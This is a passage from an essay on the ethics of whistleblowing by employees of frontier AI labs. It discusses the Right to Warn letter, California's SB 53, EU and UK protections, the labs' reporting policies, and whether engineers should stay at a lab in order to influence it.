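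A low bar for whistleblowing is also risky. If twenty employees hold the same document and each decides separately whether publishing it would do more good than harm, the most alarmed of them will decide for everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It matters most when the document could help someone build something dangerous. In that case, an employee should consult others who know its contents, or go to an official who can keep them secret, before going to a newspaper.

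### When the company has broken no law

In principle, De George's and Davis's accounts of whistleblowing apply even when no law has been broken, because De George is concerned with harm and Davis with moral wrong. The Ford Pinto, for example, met the federal safety standards of 1971, which did not yet cover fuel leaks in rear-end collisions. A lab that trains a very dangerous model may also be breaking no law, since legislators have barely begun to regulate such models.

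Whether the risk is lawful matters a great deal in practice, because a regulator who receives the engineer's emails may have no power to act on them if it is. She would then have less chance of preventing the harm, which on De George's theory weakens her duty to blow the whistle. She may also lose legal protection. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, for example, recommended that laws protect good-faith warnings about "various types of unlawful acts", which would leave out many warnings about lawful risks.

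Without a law to cite, the engineer also has to explain why the lab's conduct is wrong, and her critics can answer that she merely disagrees with company policy. Delmas's conditions help here because they cover policies that the public ought to know about and debate, whether or not those policies are wrong. A plan to let AI systems design their own successors with little human checking could be such a policy. The engineer could reveal it without proving it wrong, on the ground that a decision affecting everyone should not be a company secret.

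### When the danger is no secret

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things would go really, really badly at 25 per cent. Ford, by contrast, did not tell the public that the Pinto might burn its passengers to death.

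According to Delmas, Peter Jubb defines whistleblowing as an insider's disclosure of information about a wrong that someone is deliberately hiding. An engineer who says that her lab is building something that could kill everyone discloses no such information. She is giving a public warning, as Coxon did in September 2026.

An employee needs much less justification for a warning than for a disclosure. De George's rule about trying every internal channel first has little point if the chief executive has already said the same thing in public. She breaks no confidence and surprises nobody in management. Her main remaining obligation is honesty, and two of the conditions that Kumar and Santoro place on whistleblowers would suit a warning as well. She should say nothing that she knows to be false and nothing for which she lacks adequate evidence.

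It is harder to show that she has a duty to warn people of what they have already heard. But many of them don't believe it, and a costly resignation like Coxon's is some evidence that people at the labs do. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that people inside the lab are really afraid. Suppose also that a researcher would resign and say so with a probability of 5 per cent if they were, and 1 per cent if they were not. After she resigns, the reader should raise the 30 per cent to

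(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.01) ≈ 68 per cent

The numbers are invented, but they show how a warning can inform people without revealing a secret. The effect is weaker in practice, because in a lab with thousands of employees, a few will resign out of fear whatever the rest believe. Several warnings from people who worked closely on the models and agree on specific points are stronger evidence than one.

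Under De George's theory, such evidence could give the engineer a duty to blow the whistle if she had good reason to think it would change what legislators or the lab did, which is unlikely for one unknown engineer. The complicity theory requires her to reveal what she knows, including her own part in the work and how her colleagues talk about the risk in private, which the chief executive's speeches leave out. Her warning adds almost nothing if she only repeats that AI could be dangerous, but if she includes these details, she also answers for what she has done.

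The companies may be doing wrong even though they are open about the risks. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a stranger's life wrongs the stranger even if he announces the odds first, because the stranger has not agreed to the risk. The engineer may object that nobody asked the public, and she can do so without using confidential information.

### Warnings that fail

Suppose an employee goes public and the lab carries on. On De George's theory, whether she had a duty to speak depends on what she could reasonably have expected beforehand. If she had good reason to think that her disclosure would work, she had a duty and has met it, even though the disclosure failed. If she never had a realistic chance, she was free to go public but had no duty to, and doing so neither prevented anything nor fulfilled any obligation.

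Bouville holds in *Whistle-blowing and morality* that blowing the whistle was the wrong decision if it achieves nothing, and that it cannot be both mandatory and heroic. Judging by results is too harsh on someone who was likely to succeed but was unlucky. Kumar and Santoro discuss an employee who reports corruption to a committee that she has reason to think is involved. She runs an unreasonable risk of retaliation, and they call her motive noble but "of mere testimony". Their example is a good reason for the engineer to choose her audience carefully. A legislator drafting a bill on AI testing is probably a better audience than a board that has already rejected her complaint.

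On the complicity theory, an employee whose disclosure fails has still met her duty to reveal, because she has stopped helping the lab hide the wrong. But she remains complicit if she is still improving its models. On De George's theory, the duty to disclose can return after a failed warning. If a parliamentary inquiry opens a year later, for example, she again has a good chance of preventing harm.

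### After an employee has left

Jubb's definition covers people with current or former access to an organisation's information, so someone who has left can still be a whistleblower. *Confidentiality and its limits* discusses Ronald Haeberle, an army photographer who documented the massacre of more than 500 Vietnamese civilians by American troops at My Lai in March 1968. He returned to civilian life less than two weeks later, but gave his pictures to the press only in November 1969, after newspapers had reported the killings.

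Many people think Haeberle had a duty to come forward sooner, because he had overwhelming evidence and reason to think that such killings were continuing. The chapter also gives the opposing view that he had no such duty, because neither his army rank nor his later civilian life made him a professional with a special duty to the public. This seems a poor reason, since the next villagers to be attacked had the same claim on his evidence whatever his rank, and on De George's theory leaving the army would not have weakened that claim. If anything, a civilian could release the pictures at less risk than a serving soldier.

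On the complicity theory, it is less obvious whether the duty survives resignation, because Davis wrote his conditions for current members. Read literally, they would let the engineer escape the duty by resigning the day before she had to speak. It makes more sense to ask whether she was a voluntary member when she did the work, and whether the work still contributes to the wrongdoing, as her training methods do for as long as the lab builds on them.

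A former employee's knowledge of a lab goes out of date quickly. Someone who left in 2023 can say little about how the lab tests its models in late 2026, so on De George's theory her duty to disclose has probably weakened, unless her evidence reveals a practice the company still follows. She also can't check her impressions with former colleagues without putting them at risk. If she has evidence that matters and a realistic chance of being heard, she has a strong reason to disclose it in the first months after she leaves.

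## The Right to Warn letter and the protections that followed

An employee who reveals a danger at her company usually suffers for it, even if every theory of whistleblowing would justify her disclosure. On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after the public learned about OpenAI's exit agreements, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter asking the companies to make speaking up less harmful. Legislators have since given lab staff some of the protections the signatories wanted, which makes fear of the consequences a weaker excuse for silence.

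### Thirteen signatories and four principles

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left DeepMind. Neel Nanda still worked at DeepMind and had earlier worked at Anthropic. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

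Nanda said at the time that he had nothing to warn about at either of his employers and had signed on principle. An employee can therefore support the letter while thinking her lab's work is justified.

The signatories wrote that AI companies hold a great deal of private information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. In 2024 the companies had weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with anyone else. The signatories thought the companies' financial incentives were too strong for anyone to rely on them to volunteer it. Until governments oversaw the companies effectively, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements barred employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company that might be ignoring the problem.

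Ordinary whistleblower law was little help to the signatories because it mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* finds this gap in California's general statute, which protects workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, but not those who report a serious danger that violates none. In 2024, if an engineer told the state's attorney general that her lab was about to release a model that could help people make a biological weapon, the statute protected her only if she could point to a rule the lab was breaking.

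The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. The first was that a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with equity they had already earned.

The second principle would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The anonymity must be verifiable because a frightened employee will not trust the company's assurance that it can't identify her. Under the third principle, companies would support a culture of open criticism and let staff tell the public about risks, as long as the staff protected trade secrets.

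The fourth principle, the most contentious, asked companies not to retaliate against staff who published confidential information about a risk after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should try it first, but until then they would remain free to go public. A company that feared leaks could therefore protect itself by building a good channel.

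### Confidential information and trade secrets

Shortly afterwards, Saunders explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* which kind of information each principle covers. He defined confidential information as anything about a company that is not public. A small part of this is trade secrets and other intellectual property, which he defined as information about how the company's systems work that a competitor could use to copy them.

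| Principle | What an employee could reveal about a risk | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on criticism | Opinions and public facts | Anyone |
| 2. Anonymous channel | Any confidential information, including trade secrets | Board, regulators, independent organisation |
| 3. Open criticism | Confidential information, but not trade secrets | Anyone, including the public |
| 4. Last resort | Any confidential information, but no more than necessary | The public, once other processes have failed |

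Saunders gave the example of a company whose staff openly tell each other that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee who repeats this outside the company reveals no technical information, but a broad confidentiality agreement forbids it as strictly as it forbids sharing source code.

He gave a better example in September 2024, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had gone long periods with security weaknesses that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, steal its most advanced models. His statement contained nothing a competitor could have used to build a product, and it left out the details a thief would have needed.

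The distinction between confidential information and trade secrets works less well when information is dangerous but has no commercial value. A reliable trick for getting weapons instructions out of a model gives no competitor an advantage, so by Saunders's definition it is confidential but not a trade secret, and an employee could publish it under the third principle. Few of the letter's signatories can have wanted that. An employee who relies on this distinction should also ask whether what she reveals could help someone cause harm.

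### Objections

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who later became its head of mission alignment, criticised the letter publicly within days. He thought it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right, although information from inside a frontier lab can itself be dangerous. He also expected product teams to stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might talk about the meetings afterwards.

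The signatories partly addressed concerns about leaks by proposing that the most sensitive information go to regulators or an independent organisation, and that trade secrets stay out of the press except as a last resort. But they did not say who decides that a channel is inadequate or has failed. In one of Saunders's examples, a company promises to reply to a concern within 30 days, but an employee called Eve hears nothing, so she tells a reporter as little as she needs to. That case is easy because the company broke its promise. If it instead replies on day 29 that it has considered her concern and disagrees, Eve may think the process has failed while her managers think it has worked. Saunders conceded that the principles were not precise enough to serve as laws.

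Employees can also misjudge a risk, since each sees only part of the company and the one who goes to the press will often be the most alarmed. Executives misjudge risks too, and they have a financial reason to underestimate them. The signatories' best answer to both problems was the independent organisation, whose staff would have the expertise to assess a concern and no stake in dismissing it. If they told Eve that her fear was unfounded, she would have much weaker grounds for going public. Saunders thought such an organisation could also announce, without revealing details, that it had received several confidential concerns about a company and considered the company's conduct irresponsible.

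Achiam's point about meetings is harder to answer. Saunders replied in effect that a company is healthier if people can discuss small problems openly, because a cover-up becomes a bigger story than the problem. That may be true of the company's reputation, but it doesn't reassure a product manager who is deciding whom to invite to a meeting. A better answer is a confidential reporting system like the one in aviation. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report dangerous incidents, including their own mistakes, to NASA, which runs the system on behalf of the aviation regulator. NASA removes the pilots' names before anyone else sees the reports, and pilots have sent in well over a million. Their colleagues have little to fear, since the reports don't name them either. A system like that would threaten candour inside a lab much less than a right to talk to reporters would.

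OpenAI responded that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and the Safety and Security Committee it had set up a week earlier. The committee consisted largely of OpenAI's own directors and at first included Sam Altman, so it did not give staff the outside audience they had asked for. That October, OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish its whistleblowing policy. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had nonetheless lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

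### California's law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), cited the letter and considered whom a law should protect. Covering contractors and other outsiders might make companies more accountable, but it would also cost them more, since they might need additional channels and legal arrangements. Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026 and does not cover contractors.

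The law protects two groups of employees against retaliation. Any employee may report that her lab has broken the law, including the duties SB 53 created for large developers. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents, and they must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A smaller group of "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a catastrophic danger even if the lab has broken no law.

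This matters a great deal to an engineer whose managers dropped the safety tests that their new model was failing. If the managers also broke the lab's published framework, or told the public that the model had passed, she has evidence of a violation, and the law protects her as it would any direct employee of the lab, including a cook. But if she objects that the project is too dangerous even though the lab is following its framework, the law protects her only if she is a covered employee. Someone who improves training methods probably isn't one.

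The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that nobody yet knows how far "covered" extends. On a broad reading it includes everyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can cause a critical incident. On a narrow one it includes only the few people who study catastrophic risk, and a court may have to decide. The analysis also identifies several other people and situations that the law leaves out:

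- Contractors, though labs often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses.
- Outside organisations that test models, which get no protection if a lab retaliates against them.
- Dangers below the threshold. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- Dangers of the wrong type. The law covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and loss of control. It does not cover an attack that a person directs a model to carry out, however large.
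- Anyone who tells the public. The law protects reports to managers, the attorney general and federal authorities, but not to a newspaper, even when the danger is imminent.

A lab that retaliates risks a fine of only $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. An employee's lawsuit is a bigger threat. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove it would have dismissed her anyway, and a court can order it to stop retaliating while the case continues.

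The attorney general also has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and no federal agency has established authority over such dangers. An employee can therefore safely report a catastrophic risk to an official who can do nothing about it. On De George's theory of whistleblowing, a duty to disclose depends on a good chance of preventing the harm. By that standard, the law has made speaking less risky without doing much to strengthen the duty.

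### Washington, Brussels and London

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) could fill some of these gaps if it became law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two Republican and three Democratic colleagues. It would protect people who tell Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers about a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if nobody has broken a law. Employees who faced retaliation could get their jobs back with double the pay they had missed. Grassley has argued that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements frighten employees out of reporting. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 organisations backing the bill.

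The bill has not advanced since. Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), a tracking page updated in June 2026, still listed the latest action as its referral to a committee on the day it was introduced. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's existing Whistleblowing Directive, which forbids employers to retaliate against people who report breaches of EU law, has covered breaches of the AI Act. On the same day the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, gained formal powers to investigate companies and enforce the rules, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office has said it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues".

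The Office also runs an encrypted reporting tool. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, someone who files a report gets a confirmation within seven working days, learns within fourteen whether the Office can handle the case, and hears about any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

Anyone who learns of a breach through work can use the tool, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, warns that protection against retaliation depends on having a contract under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco without such a contract could send her evidence to Brussels, but only the Office's promise of confidentiality would protect her.

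For employees who do qualify, the Directive goes further than SB 53 because it sometimes protects people who go to the press. They may do so if they reported the breach and nobody took appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if they have reason to fear that an official report would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This is the closest any of these laws comes to the letter's fourth principle. The employee still has to report a breach of EU law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a lab that ignored a severe danger would probably be committing one.

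DeepMind's London staff are outside both systems. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects workers who disclose something they reasonably believe is likely to endanger people's health or safety, even if it is legal, and it overrides any contract that would stop them from making a protected disclosure. It protects disclosures to the press only under stricter conditions. The gap the signatories described was therefore widest in the United States, where most of them had worked.

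### The labs' own policies

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised on 12 January, is in some respects more generous than California's law. It covers contractors as well as employees. Under the policy, staff may report to any outside authority, including Congress, without notifying the company, and OpenAI promises that it cannot identify people who use its anonymous line. OpenAI also invites concerns about inadequate safeguards or emerging risks from new capabilities, even if no one has broken a rule.

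OpenAI handles these safety concerns differently from misconduct. If an employee reports fraud or an intentional breach of a safety policy, investigators gather documents, interview people and decide what happened. If she reports that a model's safeguards are too weak, the compliance team consults experts to check whether the right decision-makers have enough information. The team may then escalate her concern, as far as a board committee, or conclude that the right people have already decided. Under the policy, this is "not considered a formal investigation". The company can fairly say that colleagues often disagree about safety in good faith, and that no hotline could settle every dispute. But if an engineer thinks the right people made a reckless decision with full information, the process may only confirm that they made it.

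The policy also lists leaks to the media as misconduct, in the section that asks staff to report colleagues who break the rules. An OpenAI employee who told a reporter about a dropped safety test could therefore expect her colleagues to report her, unless the law protected her. This falls far short of the letter's third and fourth principles. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reproduces answers in which OpenAI and Google both acknowledged clauses that could limit public disclosure of safety concerns, though not reports to regulators or within the company.

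Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Staff can report anonymously through an outside firm's software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, a company co-founder, and complaints about him go to the president. AIWI credited Anthropic with being the first frontier lab to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing how well its whistleblowing system works.

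When a lab weakens a safety policy, it also weakens any promise to protect people who report breaches of that policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven experts graded nine AI companies, criticised Anthropic because the third version of its scaling policy retreated from earlier commitments to pause. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar pledges. If a lab deletes a promise to stop at a certain danger level, an employee who sees the lab pass that level no longer has a breach to report.

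The other labs have done less. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored their policies out of ten. Google got 4.9, OpenAI 4.8 and Anthropic 4.7, though Anthropic had not yet published its policy. Meta got 2.2 and Elon Musk's xAI 1.0. By July 2026 the institute's panel considered Meta's written policy reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In the best-known case, Meta persuaded an arbitrator in March 2025 to stop a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting a critical memoir. xAI promises its staff anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). But the panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so it is unclear who there would understand a technical report.

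### Whether staff trust the channels

There is little published evidence on what lab employees think of these arrangements. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know about their company's whistleblowing system or did not understand it. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the system was a trap. One respondent to its anonymous survey, quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies*, felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training.

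AIWI campaigns for stronger protections, and people with bad experiences are probably more willing to talk to it, so its interviews cannot show how common these fears are. With Coventry University, AIWI has since opened a survey to staff at six labs and plans to publish a report. The survey takes unusual precautions to keep respondents anonymous. Even naming their employer is optional, which will make it harder to compare the labs.

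Evidence from other industries suggests that the fears of retaliation are reasonable. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 per cent of the whistleblowers, and speaking up damaged the careers of 43 to 57 per cent. These figures are ranges because information was missing for some cases. Four whistleblowers received death threats. At least 87 per cent seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and fear of retaliation had held back over 40 per cent.

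The sample includes only famous people whose disclosures had an effect. It leaves out people who reported a problem quietly and saw it fixed, and people whose employers silenced them. The figures may therefore be too high or too low for an ordinary employee.

Between 20 and 33 per cent of the whistleblowers had been complicit in the wrongdoing. One might expect a higher share if complicity creates a duty to speak, as Davis holds, but complicit people also have more to lose by exposing a wrong, since they may expose themselves.

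It also seems to matter where a person reports first. AIWI cites figures from the SEC, the US financial regulator. About 75 per cent of the people whose reports earned rewards in 2021 had first raised the problem inside their company, and 95 per cent of the documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. If both figures described the same population, the relative risk of retaliation for those who reported internally first would be

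(0.95 / 0.75) / (0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 6.3

The two groups are not the same, so the true ratio could be quite different, but the direction makes sense because an employer cannot punish someone it does not know about. This complicates De George's advice to exhaust internal channels before going outside, since following it may expose an employee to the punishment that would later excuse her silence. An anonymous channel helps, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly bar a company from trying to find out who used it. Identifying the person may not be difficult if only six people knew about the dropped tests.

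### Cost as an excuse for silence

Bellaby thinks a whistleblower no longer has a duty to speak if the harm to her would be severe enough, and Lepora and Goodin hold people less responsible for what they do under pressure. On either view, making it safer to speak also weakens the excuse for silence. Bullock and Arnold (2025), writing as lawyers, make the same connection, arguing that protection from retaliation makes insiders more willing to accept the personal consequences of coming forward.

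Suppose that retaliation would cost the engineer $1 million in unvested shares and lost earnings, and that the chance of it is 60 per cent. Her expected loss is $600,000. If she could recover half of her losses on average through a lawsuit, her expected loss would fall to $300,000. If reporting anonymously also cut the chance of retaliation to 10 per cent, it would fall to $50,000. Someone who thinks that an employee should give up $400,000 to prevent a grave danger to the public, but not $600,000, would blame her for staying silent only if the law protected her. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that anonymity would help her more than compensation. American law is weaker on anonymity, and California does not require its attorney general to keep a report anonymous or confidential.

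A court can award back pay to an engineer who speaks out, but it cannot make her colleagues trust her again or make another lab want to hire her. Most American employees can be fired without any stated reason, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that an OpenAI employee who loses her job may also lose lucrative future payouts. If the company slowly isolates her instead of firing her, retaliation will be hard to prove.

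How good her excuse for staying silent is now depends on what she knows and whom she would tell. If she has proof that her lab broke its own framework, the law protects her when she reports it to the attorney general, and she needs a strong reason not to. If she would have to give it to a newspaper, American law protects her little, and her excuse is still mostly as good as before. If she has no secret to reveal and only wants to say that the work frightens her, the main danger in 2024 was losing her equity, and that danger has mostly gone. She may still lose her job if she speaks while employed, but a former employee has much less to fear.

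SB 53 also makes it harder for employees to plead ignorance. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), companies must give employees written notice of their rights every year, and employees must acknowledge it. A large developer must also send monthly updates to anyone who uses its internal reporting channel and summarise the reports for its directors every quarter. Once the engineer has signed the acknowledgement, she can hardly say that she had no idea where to take her concerns. She could still reasonably say that she did not think she was a covered employee, since lawyers also disagree about who is covered.

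These changes do not apply backwards. Someone who kept quiet in April 2024, with her savings at stake and no protection for reporting a lawful danger, may have had a complete excuse. If she still works at the lab and the danger continues, she has to ask whether that excuse still holds. The same is true for people who signed OpenAI's old agreement and have since been released from it.

The new channels also should not shift the blame from the companies to their staff. The Institute for Law & AI criticises SB 53 for relying on an ill-defined group of employees to report catastrophic dangers instead of requiring the companies to do so. An employee who fails to report what her employer was hiding shares responsibility for the silence, but the employer chose to hide it and had far less to fear from disclosing it.

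Finally, the risks of speaking out excuse only silence. An engineer who is afraid to report her lab can still stop improving its models by moving to other work or resigning, neither of which requires her to reveal anything. If she keeps improving them, she needs a separate justification.

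## Staying in order to exert influence

An engineer who keeps improving models that she thinks endanger everyone usually justifies it by what she can achieve inside the lab. She may be able to do safety work there that she couldn't do elsewhere, keep a less careful person out of her job, or object when it matters most. Some of the people who fear advanced AI most have joined frontier labs for reasons like these.

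### The case for being inside

Joe Carlsmith studied the dangers of AI for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out the character and values of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the probability that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits. He joined even though he thought that Anthropic might well play an important part in such a catastrophe, and that a wiser world would not yet let any company try to build superintelligence.

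Carlsmith expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. A frontier lab can do some things better than outsiders can, such as showing the rest of the industry how to test for danger or giving the public credible evidence of it. He also thought that someone can be right to work at an organisation that does harm overall if their own presence there does good. He didn't want people worried about AI to put all their effort into slowing it down, because a slowdown helps mainly by giving safety researchers more time, and somebody has to do that research.

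Much safety research requires the newest models. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which universities could not afford. But Transformer also reported that some lab employees have little more access than academics, so a safety researcher who stays for the access should check that she has it.

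Work that makes the models more capable is harder to defend. In the forum discussion *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a commenter who put the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 50 per cent still advised capability researchers to stay. The commenter argued that their replacements would probably be almost as good at the work and care far less about the danger, and that researchers who stayed could later be among many staff trying to persuade their bosses to pause. When someone else suggested striking for a pause at once, the commenter thought a strike would only get people fired now, but might achieve something in a year or two.

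Hirschman's exception for officials of very dangerous states has the same weakness, since a person can say "in a year or two" every year.

### George the chemist

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to support him and their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and wants to refuse. The colleague answers that the research will go ahead anyway, and that if George refuses, the post will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will push the research forward with more zeal.

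A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences, has to say that George should obviously accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams thought this was the wrong answer because each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions. If George has to drop his deepest convictions whenever someone else's plans make that useful, they are hardly his convictions any more.

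The colleague's argument is also weaker for the engineer than for George. George could do good at the laboratory only by doing the job less well than his rival. An engineer who takes pride in her work, and whose managers keep promoting her, may well be speeding the lab up. She could work slowly on purpose, but then she would be deceiving her employer, and she would soon lose the influence she says she is staying for, since managers listen to people whose work they value. It is difficult to use both the argument from replacement and the argument from influence, because the first works best for a mediocre engineer and the second for an excellent one.

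George also knows who would get the post, but the engineer doesn't know who the lab would hire next. It could be someone who joined because she was worried about AI.

Williams accepted that consequences can sometimes justify taking part in a wrong. In his other example, a captain who is about to shoot twenty villagers offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams thought that Jim should probably accept, though he denied that this was obvious. Jim can save nineteen people on the spot, and the villagers are begging him to do it. The engineer would take part for a small chance of preventing harm years from now, and the people at risk have not asked her to.

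### Arendt on the lesser evil

In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who had fled Nazi Germany, summarised how German officials defended themselves after the war for having kept their posts. They said they had stayed to prevent worse things from happening, whereas people who withdrew from public life had thought only of their own salvation. Arendt granted that this might have made political sense if the officials had tried to overthrow the regime from inside, but most had not.

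She objected that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". The persecution of the Jews in Germany advanced step by step, and people accepted each measure because refusing would supposedly have made things worse. They compared each measure with the next worse possibility and lost sight of where they had begun.

No AI company has done anything comparable, but employees can lose sight of their original standards even if nobody misleads them. Several labs have weakened their published safety policies since 2024, and an employee can accept each revision because her lab is still more careful than its rivals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. If all the labs become less careful at the same rate, comparing them with one another will never give her a reason to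 leave, so she needs to compare her lab with what she thought acceptable when she joined.

Arendt also thought that complete powerlessness was a valid excuse for not acting politically. An engineer with no say in what her lab does can use this excuse for not changing its course, but then she can't also claim that she stays for her influence.

### Compromise

Lepora and Goodin are more sympathetic to people who stay, partly because of what aid workers faced after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. More than a million people fled to camps in neighbouring countries. The organisers of the genocide controlled many of the camps, taxed the aid and used it to prepare new attacks. Doctors from Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) were keeping refugees alive but also helping to supply mass murderers. MSF's French section withdrew in November 1994. Its Belgian and Dutch sections stayed to press for changes and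 left during 1995.

On Lepora and Goodin's account, all these doctors had to justify their aid, because they knew what it made possible. Whether staying was justified depended on how much they added to the killers' power and how much they did for the refugees. A doctor who weighed the two and decided to stay did not have to be ashamed of that, but she was still contributing to the wrong, even if she had weighed them correctly.

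They also treat a compromise as an agreement in which each side gives up something it cares about on principle. By that definition, an engineer who keeps quiet about her objections and gets nothing in return has given in, and an employee who says she has compromised with her lab should be able to name what the lab gave up. Carlsmith can name something, because Anthropic agreed before he started that he could publish what he liked about AI without its approval, as long as he spoke only for himself and did not write about his work there.

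What the potential victims want also matters. Lepora and the philosopher Joseph Millum have written about doctors whom torturers ask to treat a prisoner so that the torture can continue. They think a doctor may sometimes be right to help, and that it matters a great deal whether the prisoner wants the treatment. The engineer can't ask eight billion people whether they want her to stay, but she could at least tell them enough to form an opinion.

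### A sum with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that a decisive moment comes while the engineer is at the lab, such as a vote on whether to release a dangerous model. The chance that she would still be willing to object by then is 0.3, and the chance that her objection would avert a catastrophe is 0.002. By staying, she averts a catastrophe with probability

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.002 = 0.00012

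But she is a little better at her job than her replacement would be, so dangerous models arrive slightly sooner. Suppose this adds 0.00005 to the probability of catastrophe. On balance, she still lowers it by 0.00007. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, she saves 560,000 lives in expectation, so someone who reasons this way would understandably feel obliged to stay.

The result depends on how likely she is to object when the time comes:

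| Chance that she still objects | Risk averted by staying | Risk added by her work | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00012 | 0.00005 | Staying lowers the risk by 0.00007 |
| 0.125 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | Staying makes no difference |
| 0.1 | 0.00004 | 0.00005 | Staying raises the risk by 0.00001 |

Her willingness to object is the number she is most likely to overestimate, because people don't like to think they will keep quiet. It may also fall with time. If it starts at 0.3 and drops by a fifth each year, it will be below the break-even point of 0.125 after four years. Thomson's colleagues kept saving their influence for a more important occasion, which is a reason to expect some decline.

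The table also assumes that she would achieve nothing outside the lab. If she could lower the risk by 0.00003 through campaigning or independent research, staying is better only if she avoids more than 0.00008 of risk there, which requires a willingness of over 0.2. For a safety researcher whose work doesn't make the models more capable, the risk in the third column may be zero, and staying is much easier to defend.

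### What the sum can't settle

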